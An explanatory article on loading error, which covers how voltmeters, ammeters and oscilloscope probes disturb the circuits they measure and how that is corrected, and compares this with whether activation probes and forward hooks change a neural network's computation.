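# Loading error in neural network probing: when a probe changes or distorts the activations it reads

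## What loading error is and what a probe reads

Loading error is the error that arises when connecting a measuring instrument changes the quantity it is meant to measure. The term comes from electrical engineering. A voltmeter draws a little current from the circuit under test, so it shows a lower voltage than was there before. Researchers study neural networks with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers to find out what information those numbers carry. Whether a probe can cause loading error depends on how and when the researcher attaches it. How much of the reading comes from the probe itself is a separate question, though the two are easily confused.

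### Disturbance in ordinary measurement

A tyre gauge causes a loading error because it has to open the valve to measure the pressure, which lets air out. Kia warns drivers in its car manual, *Tyre pressure gauge*, that some air will escape as they begin and that more will escape if they don't press firmly. The gauge then shows the pressure after this loss. The loss hardly matters for a car tyre, but a narrow bicycle tyre holds far less air, so losing the same amount lowers its pressure more. The size of a loading error therefore depends on the system as well as the instrument.

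Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for this in the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, maintains the VIM. Entry 2.3 defines the *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition defined it as the particular quantity subject to measurement, which does not distinguish what a person wants to measure from what the instrument responds to. In a 2014 annotation, JCGM makes this distinction explicit and adds that it often lets people calculate the quantity they want from the one they measured.

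According to Note 3 to the same entry, the measurement, including the measuring system and the conditions, might change the phenomenon, body or substance so that the quantity being measured differs from the measurand. In that case, "adequate correction is necessary". JCGM gives two examples. In the first, connecting a voltmeter with significant internal conductance to a battery lowers the potential difference between the terminals. The undisturbed value can be calculated from the internal resistances of the battery and the meter, using the voltage-divider formula. In the second, a steel rod lies in a room at 23 °C when the measurand is its length at 20 °C. Only the battery example is a case of loading error, because the rod's length is changed by the room's temperature rather than by the measuring instrument. The entry does not use the term "loading error".

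The third edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* dates from 2008, with minor corrections in 2012. ISO/IEC's draft of the fourth edition went to a vote between April and July 2026, and measurand is still entry 2.3.

### Layers, activations and the steps of a probing experiment

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. Training sets the weights. For each example, a formula scores how wrong the network's output was, and a calculation that runs backwards from the output to the earliest layer (backpropagation) works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error. Together, these directions form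 the gradient. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations differ from input to input.

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer's layers as reading from and writing to a shared "residual stream". Each component adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on language models in live use, the stream has become the standard place to attach a probe.

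Researchers train probes because nobody can look at thousands of activation values and see what they represent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) works through a simple case. A model translates between English and French, and a researcher wants to know whether the activations of its first hidden layer reveal which language the input was in.

1. The researcher freezes the model, meaning that its weights will not change while the probe trains.
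2. The researcher runs many sentences through the model and records the activation at the chosen layer for each one.
3. Each recorded activation gets a label with the true answer, English or French.
4. The probe trains on these pairs. Its first guesses are random, and each error adjusts the probe's own parameters until the error stops falling. A common choice is a linear probe, which does little more than take a weighted sum of the numbers for each possible answer and pick the largest.
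5. The researcher tests the probe on labelled activations that played no part in its training. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, the score on this held-out set is the measure of how well the activations encode the property.

If the probe does well, the activations carry information about the linguistic property it predicts. The model need not have been built to report that property. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a model that judges the sentiment of a text and a probe that reads parts of speech from it. Belinkov also points out that the probe's score depends on the model, the model's training data, the probe, and the probe's training data. People usually quote the score as a fact about the model alone.

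Probing is about a decade old. Belinkov traces it to work in 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that represent single words. For most of its history, researchers used probing as a laboratory diagnostic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's Gemini models, describes how researchers have since turned it into a safety monitor that looks for high-stakes interactions or deceptive intent while a model is running. Such monitors need little extra computation because, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes, a probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway.

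### Thermometers that must not influence the model

The rule that a probe must not disturb the model it measures is as old as the term "probe". Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to every layer of several image-recognition networks and called them probes. They compared these probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once, and they committed to never influencing the model by measuring it. Unlike ordinary thermometers, the probes had trainable parameters, which Alain and Bengio allowed only if they did not influence the model either.

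Alain and Bengio had to enforce this condition because they wanted to study networks during training as well as afterwards. When a probe and a model learn at the same time, backpropagation carries the probe's error through the activation and into the weights that produced it. Training would then push the model towards activations that suit the probe. They prevented this with a stop-gradient, an instruction that passes the activation to the probe unchanged but blocks any training signal from going back (`tf.stop_gradient` in the programming library TensorFlow). Keeping the probe's parameters separate from the model's has the same effect. In their diagrams, they marked the connection with the symbol for a diode, an electronic component that lets current through in only one direction.

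The precaution is hardly needed when the model is already trained. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Alain and Bengio found it faster to run the images through the model once, save the activations to a hard drive and train the probes from there. They could read about 6,000 examples a second from the drive, against 100 a second when the model had to process each image again. A probe trained on a saved file has no connection to the model. The thermometer comparison understates this separation, since a real thermometer takes up a little heat from whatever it touches. *Unboxing the Black Box* says that the probe "does not interact with the neural network", which is true when the model is frozen but not when the probe's gradient reaches it.

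A probe that doesn't disturb the activations can still be misread. Alain and Bengio specified that their measurand was linear separability, meaning how well a linear classifier can sort the inputs into the right classes from one layer's activation. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate on the 1,000 ImageNet categories fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the sixteenth, with one tiny rise along the way. The error fell because the later layers arrange the remaining information in a form that a linear classifier can use. They can't hold more information about the picture than the earlier layers, because processing an input never adds information about it. The measurements were sound, but a reader who took them for amounts of information would have the wrong measurand.

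### Changing the system or adding to the reading

Another result from Alain and Bengio points to the second kind of error. They put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across the network's layers. The random layers helped by spreading the images out in a way that made them easier to sort. But the network had learned nothing about digits, so any knowledge of digits in the readings must have come from the probes.

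Instrument bias is the part of a reading that comes from the instrument and not from the system. If a tyre gauge's needle rests at two pounds per square inch when the gauge is unattached, it will read two pounds too high on every tyre, even if no air escapes. A gauge with an accurate dial and a leaky fitting has loading error instead, because it correctly reads a pressure that it has itself lowered. The owner can find the bias by looking at the unattached gauge and correct it by resetting the needle. Resetting the needle doesn't fix the leak, and to find the leak the owner needs another way to monitor the tyre while attaching the gauge.

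In the VIM, JCGM defines the similar-sounding term "instrumental bias" more broadly, as the "average of replicate indications minus a reference quantity value". If the reference value is the tyre's pressure before anyone touched it, that difference includes both the pressure lost through escaped air and the error from the bad needle. The narrower sense is more useful for probes because the two faults call for different experiments.

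Most published concerns about probes are about bias. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low, and cites Hewitt and Liang's observation that such a score may tell us more about the probe than about the model, since a probe can memorise its training labels. *Undercurrent* lists "probes learning the task themselves" among the known pitfalls. For Barez and colleagues, the problem is most serious when only a complicated probe succeeds. The model may encode the property in a complicated form, or the probe may be computing it from something else, in which case the experiment shows only that the property is computable from the activations. The forum post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that as probes become more expressive, a positive result becomes weaker evidence about the model and stronger evidence about the probe.

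The probe has not changed an activation in any of these cases, so adding a stop-gradient won't help a researcher who suspects that a large probe has memorised its labels. The reverse mistake, using a check for memorisation to look for loading error, is probably harder to notice. Suppose a probe's gradient reached the model during training and gave it a property that it would not otherwise have. A control task, in which the probe has to learn random labels, could well reveal no problem, because the property really is in the activations, even though the probe's gradient put it there.

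Readings can also shift for reasons unrelated to either fault. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* trained 768 probes and compared their verdicts when the same model ran under different technical settings, such as the number of requests processed together, which change how the arithmetic is rounded. On the prompt, where both runs read identical text, 0.076% of verdicts changed. Where rounding had led the model to generate different words, 12.9% changed, because the probe was reading different text. In 201,960 evaluations at a higher numerical precision (32-bit), none changed. The activations would have differed with no probe attached, so this case resembles the steel rod in the warm room. A probe may also correctly read, from an undisturbed model, information that the model never uses. If the intended measurand was what the model relies on, the probe has measured the wrong thing even though it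 works correctly.

### Impedance as an analogy

Electrical engineers can predict the size of a loading error because the circuit and the meter each have an impedance, a measure of how strongly they oppose current. A meter with a high input impedance draws little current, so it disturbs the circuit little. Probing has no such pair of numbers, and no interpretability paper appears to define an impedance for a probe. The closest work is *Unlocked Backpropagation using Wave Scattering* (2026), which treats the signals in a network as waves and assigns impedances to the network's states and parameters. Under a simplified model of the objective, matching the parameter impedance to the objective's curvature turns the weight update into a step of Newton's method, a classical optimisation technique. These impedances are part of a method for training the network and don't describe an instrument attached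 to it.

A probe's capacity (roughly, how many different input–output mappings it can fit) is different from the load it puts on the model, although the comparison with a voltmeter can make a big probe seem like a bad one. Alain and Bengio considered probing Inception v3, another image classifier, whose early layers produce a few million numbers per image. A single linear probe on one of those layers would have needed several gigabytes, more than the entire model, but it still would not have changed the activations it read. Alain and Bengio were concerned that a probe with so many inputs might fit anything, even random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless. To guard against this instrument bias, they gave each probe only 1,000 of the layer's numbers, chosen at random.

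## Calculating, detecting and correcting the error in a circuit

Calculating a voltmeter's loading error takes only Ohm's law: the current through a resistor is the voltage across it divided by its resistance.

### The voltage divider

Suppose a supply of E volts pushes current through two resistors in a row, first Ra and then Rb. The same current, E / (Ra + Rb), flows through both, so the voltage across Rb is

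E × Rb / (Ra + Rb)

Engineers call this circuit a voltage divider, because the resistors share the supply voltage in proportion to their resistances. To measure the voltage across Rb, a technician touches the meter's two leads to its ends. The meter has an input resistance, Rin, so some of the current now goes through the meter instead of through Rb. Rb and the meter are in parallel, so together they act like one resistor smaller than Rb, with resistance Rb × Rin / (Rb + Rin). With this value in place of Rb, the formula gives a lower voltage, which the meter shows.

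Thévenin's theorem makes the result easier to use. Between any two points, a network of voltage sources and ordinary resistors behaves like a single ideal source V in series with a single resistance Rs. V is the voltage between the points before anyone attaches a meter, and Rs is the source resistance (source impedance, if the circuit also contains capacitors or coils). For the divider, V is E × Rb / (Ra + Rb), as before, and Rs is Ra × Rb / (Ra + Rb). Attaching the meter makes a new divider out of Rs and Rin, so the meter reads

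V × Rin / (Rs + Rin)

The reading falls short of V by a fraction

Rs / (Rs + Rin)

The last expression does not contain V, so the percentage error depends only on the ratio of the meter's resistance to the source's.

| Rin divided by Rs | Reading, as a share of V | Loading error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 7.4% | 92.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90.91% | 9.09% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

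The usual rule of thumb is that the meter's resistance should be at least ten times the source resistance, Rs. Keysight's help page *Resistive Loading Effects* recommends this ratio and gives the resulting error as 9.09%, which is too much for many purposes. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes a ratio of 999, according to *Meter loading*, a page in the manual for a sensitive voltmeter. Southern Illinois University's student lab sheet *Voltage Measurements and Meter Loading Effects* (2003) applies the tenfold rule to the resistance of the component, Rb, instead of Rs. If the two resistors in the circuit are equal, Rs is half of Rb, and the error is 4.8%.

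Tony Kuphaldt works through an extreme case in an open textbook, LibreTexts' *Voltmeter Impact on Measured Circuit*. Two resistors of 250 megohms (MΩ, millions of ohms) divide a 24 V supply, so each has 12 V across it. The technician measures the lower one with a 10 MΩ meter, a common value for a digital voltmeter. Together, the meter and resistor act as a single 9.615 MΩ resistor, and the voltage across them falls to 0.8889 V. With Rs = 125 MΩ, the Thévenin form gives the same answer in one step, 12 V × 10 / (125 + 10) = 0.8889 V. The reading is accurate, since the voltage across the resistor really is 0.8889 V while the meter is connected. It returns to 12 V when the technician removes the leads.

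A meter's accuracy depends on the circuit it measures. In the physics demonstration *DMM vs. galvanometer*, staff at the University of California, Santa Barbara, connected a battery of about 6.5 V across two 1,000 Ω resistors in series. A 10 MΩ digital meter read 3.3 V across one of them, close to half the battery voltage. A needle meter with a resistance of about 1,000 Ω read 2.4 V, where the formula gives 2.2 V. On a pair of 10 MΩ resistors, the digital meter would read a third too low, because its resistance would be only twice that of the source.

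### Capacitance and fast signals

Resistance is enough for steady voltages. For changing ones, engineers use an oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time and connects to the circuit through a tip and cable that they also call a probe. The tip and cable have some capacitance, meaning that they store charge when the voltage across them rises and release it when the voltage falls. The current needed to do this comes from the circuit. The faster the voltage alternates, the more often the charge has to move, so the larger the current. A capacitance C therefore opposes an alternating current of frequency f with a reactance of

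1 / (2π × f × C)

which halves each time the frequency doubles.

The effect occurs in an ordinary multimeter, whose input HP's *Measurement Tutorial* describes as 1 MΩ in parallel with 100 picofarads (pF, trillionths of a farad). The input's impedance is still about 1 MΩ at 100 cycles a second, but falls to 160,000 Ω at 10,000 cycles and 16,000 Ω at 100,000.

Keysight's *Oscilloscope Probe Loading Experiment* has engineering students build a divider from two 10,000 Ω resistors and measure it with a probe rated at 10 MΩ and 15 pF. At 10,000 cycles a second, the output is half the input, as it should be. At 10 million cycles a second, with the same circuit and probe, the probe's reactance is only about 1,060 Ω, against a source resistance of 5,000 Ω, and the output should drop to about a tenth of the input. The reactance and resistance don't simply add, because the current through a capacitor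 is out of step with the current through a resistor.

A probe's capacitance also slows sudden changes in a signal. In Tektronix's *ABCs of Probes*, a pulse generator with 50 Ω of resistance and 20 pF of capacitance takes 2.2 nanoseconds to raise its output from 10% to 90%. A probe with 11 pF stretches this to 3.4 nanoseconds. At 50 million cycles a second, 11 pF amounts to about 290 Ω, far below the 10 MΩ printed on the probe. Tektronix's *How Oscilloscope Probes Affect Your Measurement* says most users see the 10 MΩ and stop checking. The guide partly advertises the company's low-capacitance probes, but the arithmetic supports its warning.

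With a steady voltage, capacitance delays the reading without lowering its final value. Keithley, which makes instruments for very small signals, gives the example of a 10 gigohm source (1 GΩ is 1,000 megohms) with 100 pF of capacitance in the meter and cable. The reading takes about five seconds to come within 1% of its final value, so a technician who records it sooner will get a number that is too low.

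### Changing how the circuit works

The divider formula assumes that the resistances in the circuit stay the same when the current changes, but a transistor's resistance varies. A transistor works as intended only over a certain range of currents, so the designer sets a resting current, called the operating point, to keep it within that range. An instrument that supplies or removes enough current can push the transistor out of that range.

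Keysight gives the example of a fast type of logic gate, a circuit that signals "high" with −0.8 V and "low" with −1.75 V. A 60 Ω resistor connects the gate's output to a −2 V supply. In the low state, 4.2 milliamps flow through this resistor, all of it from the gate. An engineer attaches a 500 Ω probe, whose other end is at 0 V. The probe feeds 3.5 milliamps into the resistor, which leaves only 0.7 milliamps for the gate to supply. This is close to the point where the output transistor shuts off, and the gate has trouble reaching its low level. In the high state, the same probe reduces the gate's current only from 20 to 18.4 milliamps.

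The source resistance here can't be more than 60 Ω, so the divider formula gives a loading error below 11%, even though the gate's own current has fallen by 83%. An engineer looking for the cause of an unreliable gate could find a fault that the probe had created. Capacitance can cause similar problems. In one of Tektronix's examples, a probe slows a signal so much that it arrives too late for the next part of the circuit to use.

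A probe with a higher resistance can reduce the error, but it usually has more capacitance. HP notes in an oscilloscope manual that 500 Ω and 1,000 Ω probes have the lowest capacitance of any type, so they suit measurements where timing matters most. At 50 MHz, a "10 MΩ" probe with 11 pF draws more current than a 500 Ω one. No single figure can describe how much a probe loads a circuit, because the loading also depends on the signal.

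### Ammeters need a low resistance

A voltmeter sits beside the component it measures. An ammeter measures current, and the current has to pass through it, so the technician opens the circuit and inserts the meter in line. If the source has voltage V and resistance Rs, the current without the meter is V / Rs. An ammeter of resistance Rm reduces it to V / (Rs + Rm), a relative error of

Rm / (Rs + Rm)

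This is the voltmeter's formula with the two resistances swapped. To keep the error below 0.1%, the ammeter's resistance must be less than 1/999 of the circuit's. A US Navy training text illustrates the *Ammeter Loading Effect* with 100 millivolts across 100 Ω, which gives a current of 1 milliamp. Inserting an ammeter that also has 100 Ω halves the current, by Ohm's law, to 0.5 milliamps.

The voltage drop across an ammeter is called its burden voltage. Agilent's *Digital Multimeter Tutorials* (2001) expresses the error as the burden voltage divided by the source voltage. Designers can lower the meter's resistance only so far, because many ammeters measure the small voltage across a known internal resistor. As Keithley explains, a smaller resistor produces a smaller voltage, which is harder to tell from noise. More sensitive ammeters use an amplifier to hold the voltage at their input near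 zero.

The two kinds of meter can also affect each other's readings. Students who measure a resistor's voltage and current at the same time have to connect the voltmeter either across the resistor alone or across both the resistor and the ammeter. A University of Wisconsin lab guide shows that in the first arrangement the ammeter's reading includes the current through the voltmeter, and in the second the voltmeter's reading includes the voltage across the ammeter. The student has to subtract the extra current or voltage.

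### Finding out whether a reading is loaded

A reading distorted by loading looks like any other reading. In *Technically speaking Test equipment loading effects*, from the trade magazine Urgent Communications, a technician measures across one of two 1 MΩ resistors in series on a 12 V supply, expecting 6 V, and gets 1.71 V. The supply reads 12 V, so the technician presumes the other resistor has gone bad and expects 10.29 V across it, but measures 4 V on a higher range. The two readings add up to 5.71 V instead of 12 V, although both resistors are fine.

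The change of range explains the 4 V. An older meter with a needle needs a fixed current to move the needle all the way, so its resistance is different on each range. Manufacturers quote this resistance in ohms per volt of range. If the needle needs 1 milliamp, as in one of LibreTexts' examples, the figure is 1,000 ohms per volt. The technician's meter has 20,000 ohms per volt, so its resistance is 200,000 Ω on the 10 V range and 1 MΩ on the 50 V range. The magazine's test uses this difference. If the reading rises substantially on a higher range, the meter is loading the circuit.

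Most digital voltmeters have the same resistance on every range, so this test can't detect loading with them. The alternative is to double the load. In Keysight's *Eight Hints for Better Scope Probing*, the engineer saves the oscilloscope's trace, connects a second probe of the same kind to the same point, and checks whether the trace changes. If it does, the first probe was also disturbing the circuit.

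Adding a second identical meter in parallel halves the meter resistance, and the divider formula gives the resulting drop in the reading. If one meter has ten times the source resistance, the second lowers the reading by 8.3%, close to the first meter's error of 9.1%. The drop is therefore a fair estimate of the error when loading is light. It underestimates the error when loading is heavy, because a second identical meter can at most halve the reading. On Kuphaldt's circuit, the reading would fall from 0.889 V to 0.462 V, a drop of 48%, although the first meter's error was already 93%.

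The second-probe test looks for a change in one probe's reading when another is attached. Teledyne LeCroy's *Don't Attach Multiple Probes to the Same Place at the Same Time!* describes such a change in a signal inside an LED driver, measured with two different probes, first separately and then together. An optically isolated probe showed only small negative spikes when used alone, but with the other probe attached, its spikes grew to about the size of the other's. The article warns against using such readings as measurements, which doesn't rule out using the change to detect loading. Someone who wants to compare two probes should use them one after the other and store the results.

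The technician's readings added up to 5.71 V instead of 12 V, which was also a warning, but a correct sum is only weak evidence that the readings are right. In another lesson on CircuitBread, Kuphaldt suggests connecting two voltmeters at once, one across each resistor. Their readings will always add up to the supply voltage, but will probably still be wrong. For example, 250 MΩ and 125 MΩ resistors in series divide 24 V into 16 V and 8 V, but two 10 MΩ meters would read 12.2 V and 11.8 V. These readings add up to 24 V because both are correct for the circuit with the meters connected, in which the meters carry most of the current.

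Urgent Communications also describes a test in which the technician connects one voltmeter to the end of a chain of amplifiers, then touches a second voltmeter to a point near the beginning while watching the first. If the first meter's reading hardly changes, the second meter isn't disturbing the chain much. The test fails if a limiter, a stage that holds its output at a fixed level, lies between the two points, because it can hide a serious disturbance. Since the method requires no resistance values or formula, it carries over to neural networks better than the others do. A researcher can compare a model's outputs with and without a probe attached, although a later layer might cancel out a change made earlier and hide it as a limiter would.

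### Drawing less current

Moving the probe is the easiest remedy. Tektronix advises looking for another point that carries the same signal with a lower source impedance, such as a transistor's emitter instead of its collector.

Otherwise the engineer needs a better meter, such as one with an amplifier at its input. The amplifier lets the measured voltage control current from the meter's own battery, so the circuit no longer has to supply the current that moves the needle. This reduces loading by hundreds or thousands of times, according to LibreTexts. Electrometers are the most extreme meters of this kind, and typically have an input resistance above 100 million megohms, according to Keithley. On Kuphaldt's circuit, an electrometer would read only about 15 microvolts too low.

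At this level the cable can matter more than the meter. If the cable's insulation leaks with a resistance of 100 GΩ, the reading on the same circuit drops by 15 millivolts, a thousand times the drop caused by the meter. Keithley warns that such errors are hard to spot because the false reading can be steady. A guard reduces the error by using an amplifier to keep the cable's shield at almost the same voltage as the wire inside it. This leaves very little voltage across the insulation, so very little current leaks through. For a 10 GΩ source and the same cable, guarding reduces the error from about 9% to less than 0.001%.

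The null-balance method, which is much older than electronic amplifiers, applies the same idea to the whole measurement. LibreTexts describes how to use it on the 250 MΩ divider.

1. The technician connects one side of an adjustable voltage source to the bottom of the lower resistor.
2. Between the other side of the source and the top of the resistor goes a null detector, a sensitive device that only has to show whether there is any voltage across it.
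3. The technician adjusts the source until the detector shows zero. The two voltages are now equal, so no current flows between the circuit and the source.
4. An ordinary voltmeter connected to the adjustable source gives the answer, 12 V. This meter draws current too, but the adjustable source supplies it.

The detector can be a pair of headphones with a switch. As long as the voltages differ, pressing the switch makes a click, and the technician adjusts the source until the clicks stop. (A small transformer makes the clicks louder.)

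In principle, the load at balance is exactly zero, which no voltmeter with a finite resistance can achieve. In practice, the detector can't show voltages below some minimum. A high source resistance makes a small imbalance even harder to detect, because most of the imbalance then falls across the source instead of the detector. The method thus replaces a loading error with a limit on sensitivity, which is preferable because the technician can improve the detector without disturbing the circuit any further. Current does flow before balance, so the method suits a steady voltage that recovers from being disturbed.

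### Correcting the reading afterwards

If the technician knows both resistances, no better meter is necessary. Rearranging the divider formula gives the undisturbed voltage as the reading multiplied by

1 + Rs / Rin

For Kuphaldt's circuit, this is 0.8889 V × 13.5, or 12 V. The VIM's note on measurands calls for this kind of correction.

The meter's resistance is usually in its manual and is easy to measure. In the blog post *Measuring Voltmeter Input Impedance*, Hollos and Hollos connected 12 V to an old multimeter through a 1 MΩ resistor and read 10.98 V. They calculated a resistance of 10 MΩ from this, although their figures come closer to 10.8. The difference hardly matters on an ordinary circuit, but on Kuphaldt's, someone who used 10.8 MΩ in the correction when the meter really had 10 would get 11.2 V instead of 12. With heavier loading, more of the final answer comes from the correction,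 so the technician has to know the values used in it more exactly.

The source resistance is often unknown. *Voltage measurement with automated correction for input impedance errors*, a patent application by Moghissi and Yunovich (2005), addresses this problem for buried pipelines. Checking a pipeline's protection against corrosion means measuring the voltage between the pipe and an electrode in the soil, preferably to within a millivolt, through soil whose resistance can range from a few hundred ohms to 500,000. The older practice was to raise the meter's input resistance in steps until the reading stopped changing. Moghissi and Yunovich objected that this still gives an approximation, and that meters with a very high resistance pick up electrical noise. They proposed taking two readings at two known input resistances and calculating the voltage from them.

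Call the input resistances R1 and R2, and the readings V1 and V2. The divider formula for each reading, turned around, gives

R1 / V1 = (R1 + Rs) / V

R2 / V2 = (R2 + Rs) / V

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the unknown Rs:

R1 / V1 − R2 / V2 = (R1 − R2) / V

and therefore

V = (R1 − R2) / (R1 / V1 − R2 / V2)

On Kuphaldt's circuit, a 10 MΩ meter reads 0.8889 V and a 20 MΩ meter reads 1.6552 V. The true voltage is the difference between the two meter resistances, divided by the difference between their ratios of resistance to reading: (10 − 20) / (11.250 − 12.083) = −10 / −0.833 = 12 V. The calculation gives the correct voltage although both readings were more than 85% too low. The same method gives the correct 6 V from the technician's confusing readings of 1.71 V and 4 V, taken at meter resistances of 200,000 Ω and 1 MΩ.

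Moghissi and Yunovich conclude that neither input resistance has to be much larger than that of the circuit. This is algebraically correct, but the readings must be very accurate, because the bottom of the fraction is a small difference between two larger numbers, which magnifies small errors. Rounding the readings to 0.889 V and 1.655 V changes the answer to 11.96 V. If the second reading is 1% too high, the answer is 14 V, and if it's 1% too low, the answer is 10.5 V. With meters of 100 MΩ and 1,000 MΩ, the same 1% error would change the answer only to about 12.15 V. The correction works best when the reading from at least one of the meters needs little correction. The patent application suggests taking more than two readings, which would help average out random errors.

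A version of the formula also applies to the second-probe test. If V1 is the reading with one meter and V2 the reading with two identical ones, then

V = V1 × V2 / (2 × V2 − V1)

and the technician doesn't even need to know the meters' resistance. It is just as sensitive to small errors. All these corrections also depend on the circuit behaving like a fixed source and a fixed resistance. For the logic gate that the probe had pushed towards shutting off, they would return a number, but there would be no reason to trust it.

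### Bias current and offset

Some error remains however high the input resistance is, because the transistors at a meter's input leak a small current, called the input bias current. This current flows through the source resistance (Rs) and changes the voltage there. According to Keithley, the error equals the bias current times Rs and can go in either direction. For example, a trillionth of an amp through a 10 GΩ source produces an error of 10 millivolts, so a 10 V source would read 9.99 V or 10.01 V.

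Raising the meter's input resistance (Rin) doesn't reduce the error from bias current, because that current comes from the meter, not the circuit. A lower Rin would let part of the current return through the meter. Agilent lists a bias current of about 30 picoamps for one of its multimeters, doubling for every 8 °C above 30 °C. In Kuphaldt's circuit, 30 picoamps would shift the reading by 3.75 millivolts. That is far less than the ordinary loading error of 148 millivolts when Rin is 10 GΩ. If Rin were 1,000 GΩ, the loading error would be only 1.5 millivolts, and the bias current would cause the larger error.

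Manufacturers disagree about whether input bias current is a loading error. Fluke's *8842A Instruction Manual* treats it as a separate source of error from circuit loading, whereas *Measurement Fundamentals*, a multimeter tutorial, describes it as a loading error. Both classifications are reasonable, because the current comes from the instrument but changes the voltage in the circuit.

An offset is simpler. The meter gives a reading even with no input, like the tyre gauge needle that rests at two pounds. The offset drifts with time and temperature, so Keithley recommends checking it regularly. Many electrometers have a switch that shows the internal offset so that the user can subtract it. For an ammeter, the user puts a metal cap over the input, waits more than five minutes and reads the remaining current.

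A technician can check an ordinary voltmeter's offset by touching its two leads together, which should give a reading of zero. This check detects only offset, because the source resistance between the joined leads is practically zero and so neither bias current nor loading affects the reading. A meter that passes will still read 0.889 V on Kuphaldt's circuit.

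## Attaching a probe without changing the model's computation

A voltmeter must draw some current from a circuit to measure its voltage, but a computer can copy a number without changing the original. A probe that works on copies of a frozen model's activations therefore has no loading error. However, the code that makes the copies can change the computation, and so can the settings the researcher uses to run the model.

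### Hooks and copies

To run a model, the software passes an input through the layers in order, which engineers call the forward pass. The usual way to read an activation during this pass is a hook, a small function that the researcher attaches to a layer. PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, runs the hook every time the layer has computed an output. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the hook can return a new value, which replaces the layer's output, or return nothing, which leaves the output alone. Researchers use replacement to edit activations in experiments, but a probe only needs a hook that returns nothing:

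```
def read(layer, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.detach().clone())
```

Here `detach` stops the probe's gradients from reaching the model, and `clone` copies the activations to separate memory. The next layer receives the original output. The researcher then removes the hook and trains the probe on the saved copies.

The next layer's output depends only on its weights and the input it receives. The probe changes neither, whatever its size, so it is equivalent to a meter with infinite input resistance, which no real meter has. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which detect harmful content, have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the language model they read, Llama-3.1-8B. Even a probe larger than its model, like the one Alain and Bengio considered for Inception v3, would leave the model's outputs unchanged.

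### Delays and the probe effect

Copying takes time, and in some software a delay is enough to change the result. *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs* (Gait, 1986) describes this problem in programs whose parts run at the same time. If a bug appears only when one part finishes before another, the delay from added measuring code can hide it. For example, the bug may disappear when a programmer adds a line to print a value, then return when the programmer deletes that line.

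Language models usually run on GPUs, chips that do many additions at once. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He argues that the typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first. This contradicts a common belief that models' results vary because the additions finish in an unpredictable order. To demonstrate, he repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets the same answer each time, to the last bit.

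On a live server, a delay could still affect the model's outputs indirectly. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many requests are waiting. He found that the batch size affects how the results are rounded. A slow hook could let more requests pile up and so change the outputs slightly, even if it never modifies an activation directly.

### Faults in the hook

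A hook changes the model's computation if it edits the output in place, overwriting the numbers in memory instead of making new ones. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 5, 10) and the hook divides this by 10 in place before saving it. The next layer then receives (0.3, 0.5, 1.0), even though the hook returned nothing. In a transformer, the layer's output is a running total to which later components add their outputs, and those additions now count for ten times as much relative to it. Using `detach` without `clone` doesn't prevent this, because the detached activation shares memory with the original. The forum question *Why not modify forward hook output?* quotes a rule formerly in PyTorch's documentation that a hook "should not modify the input or output".

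Without `clone`, a later step in the model can also overwrite the saved activation. The model's computation is unaffected, but the probe trains on values from the wrong point in it. *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a troubleshooting guide for the activation-reading and editing library TransformerLens, recommends searching for in-place operations when a hook fails.

A software update can break a hook. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a change in version 4.54 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library of code for most open models. The layers of Llama and Qwen models used to return a short list whose first item was the activations, but now they return the activations directly. Old code that takes the first item gets only the first example in the batch, without an error message. Dumas says the change caused bugs in many experiments. It didn't disturb the models, so it is a fault in the reading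 rather than a loading error.

### Reading attention weights

In a transformer, each token (a word or part of a word) has its own activation at every layer. A step called attention passes information between tokens, and the attention weights set how much each token receives from each of the others. Researchers often want to read these weights, but requesting them can make the software compute attention differently.

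Attention weights can take up a lot of memory. A text of 1,000 tokens has up to a million of them in each set, and a layer has many sets. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that the basic routine, "eager", builds the whole table of attention weights, while faster routines rearrange the calculation to avoid the memory traffic. A probe may therefore have no complete table to read when the model uses a fast routine. Documentation in Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa* says that if a user requests the attention weights while using SDPA, a fast routine, the software shows a warning and falls back to eager.

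The two routines perform the same mathematics but round differently. TransformerLens developers measure such differences in logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. When they compare their library with the original model in 32-bit arithmetic, the largest difference is typically below 0.00005 with eager attention and below 0.0005 with SDPA.

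The fallback has also caused a real error. Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* repaired a fault in the mask, which determines the tokens that each token can attend to. The fault arose when users requested attention weights, and it had been copied into the code for Gemma, OLMo and other models. Anyone affected was studying a computation that the model performed only when someone requested the weights, which is loading error in the full sense. A researcher can avoid it by using the eager routine for every run, including runs without a probe.

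### Batch size, precision and inference engine

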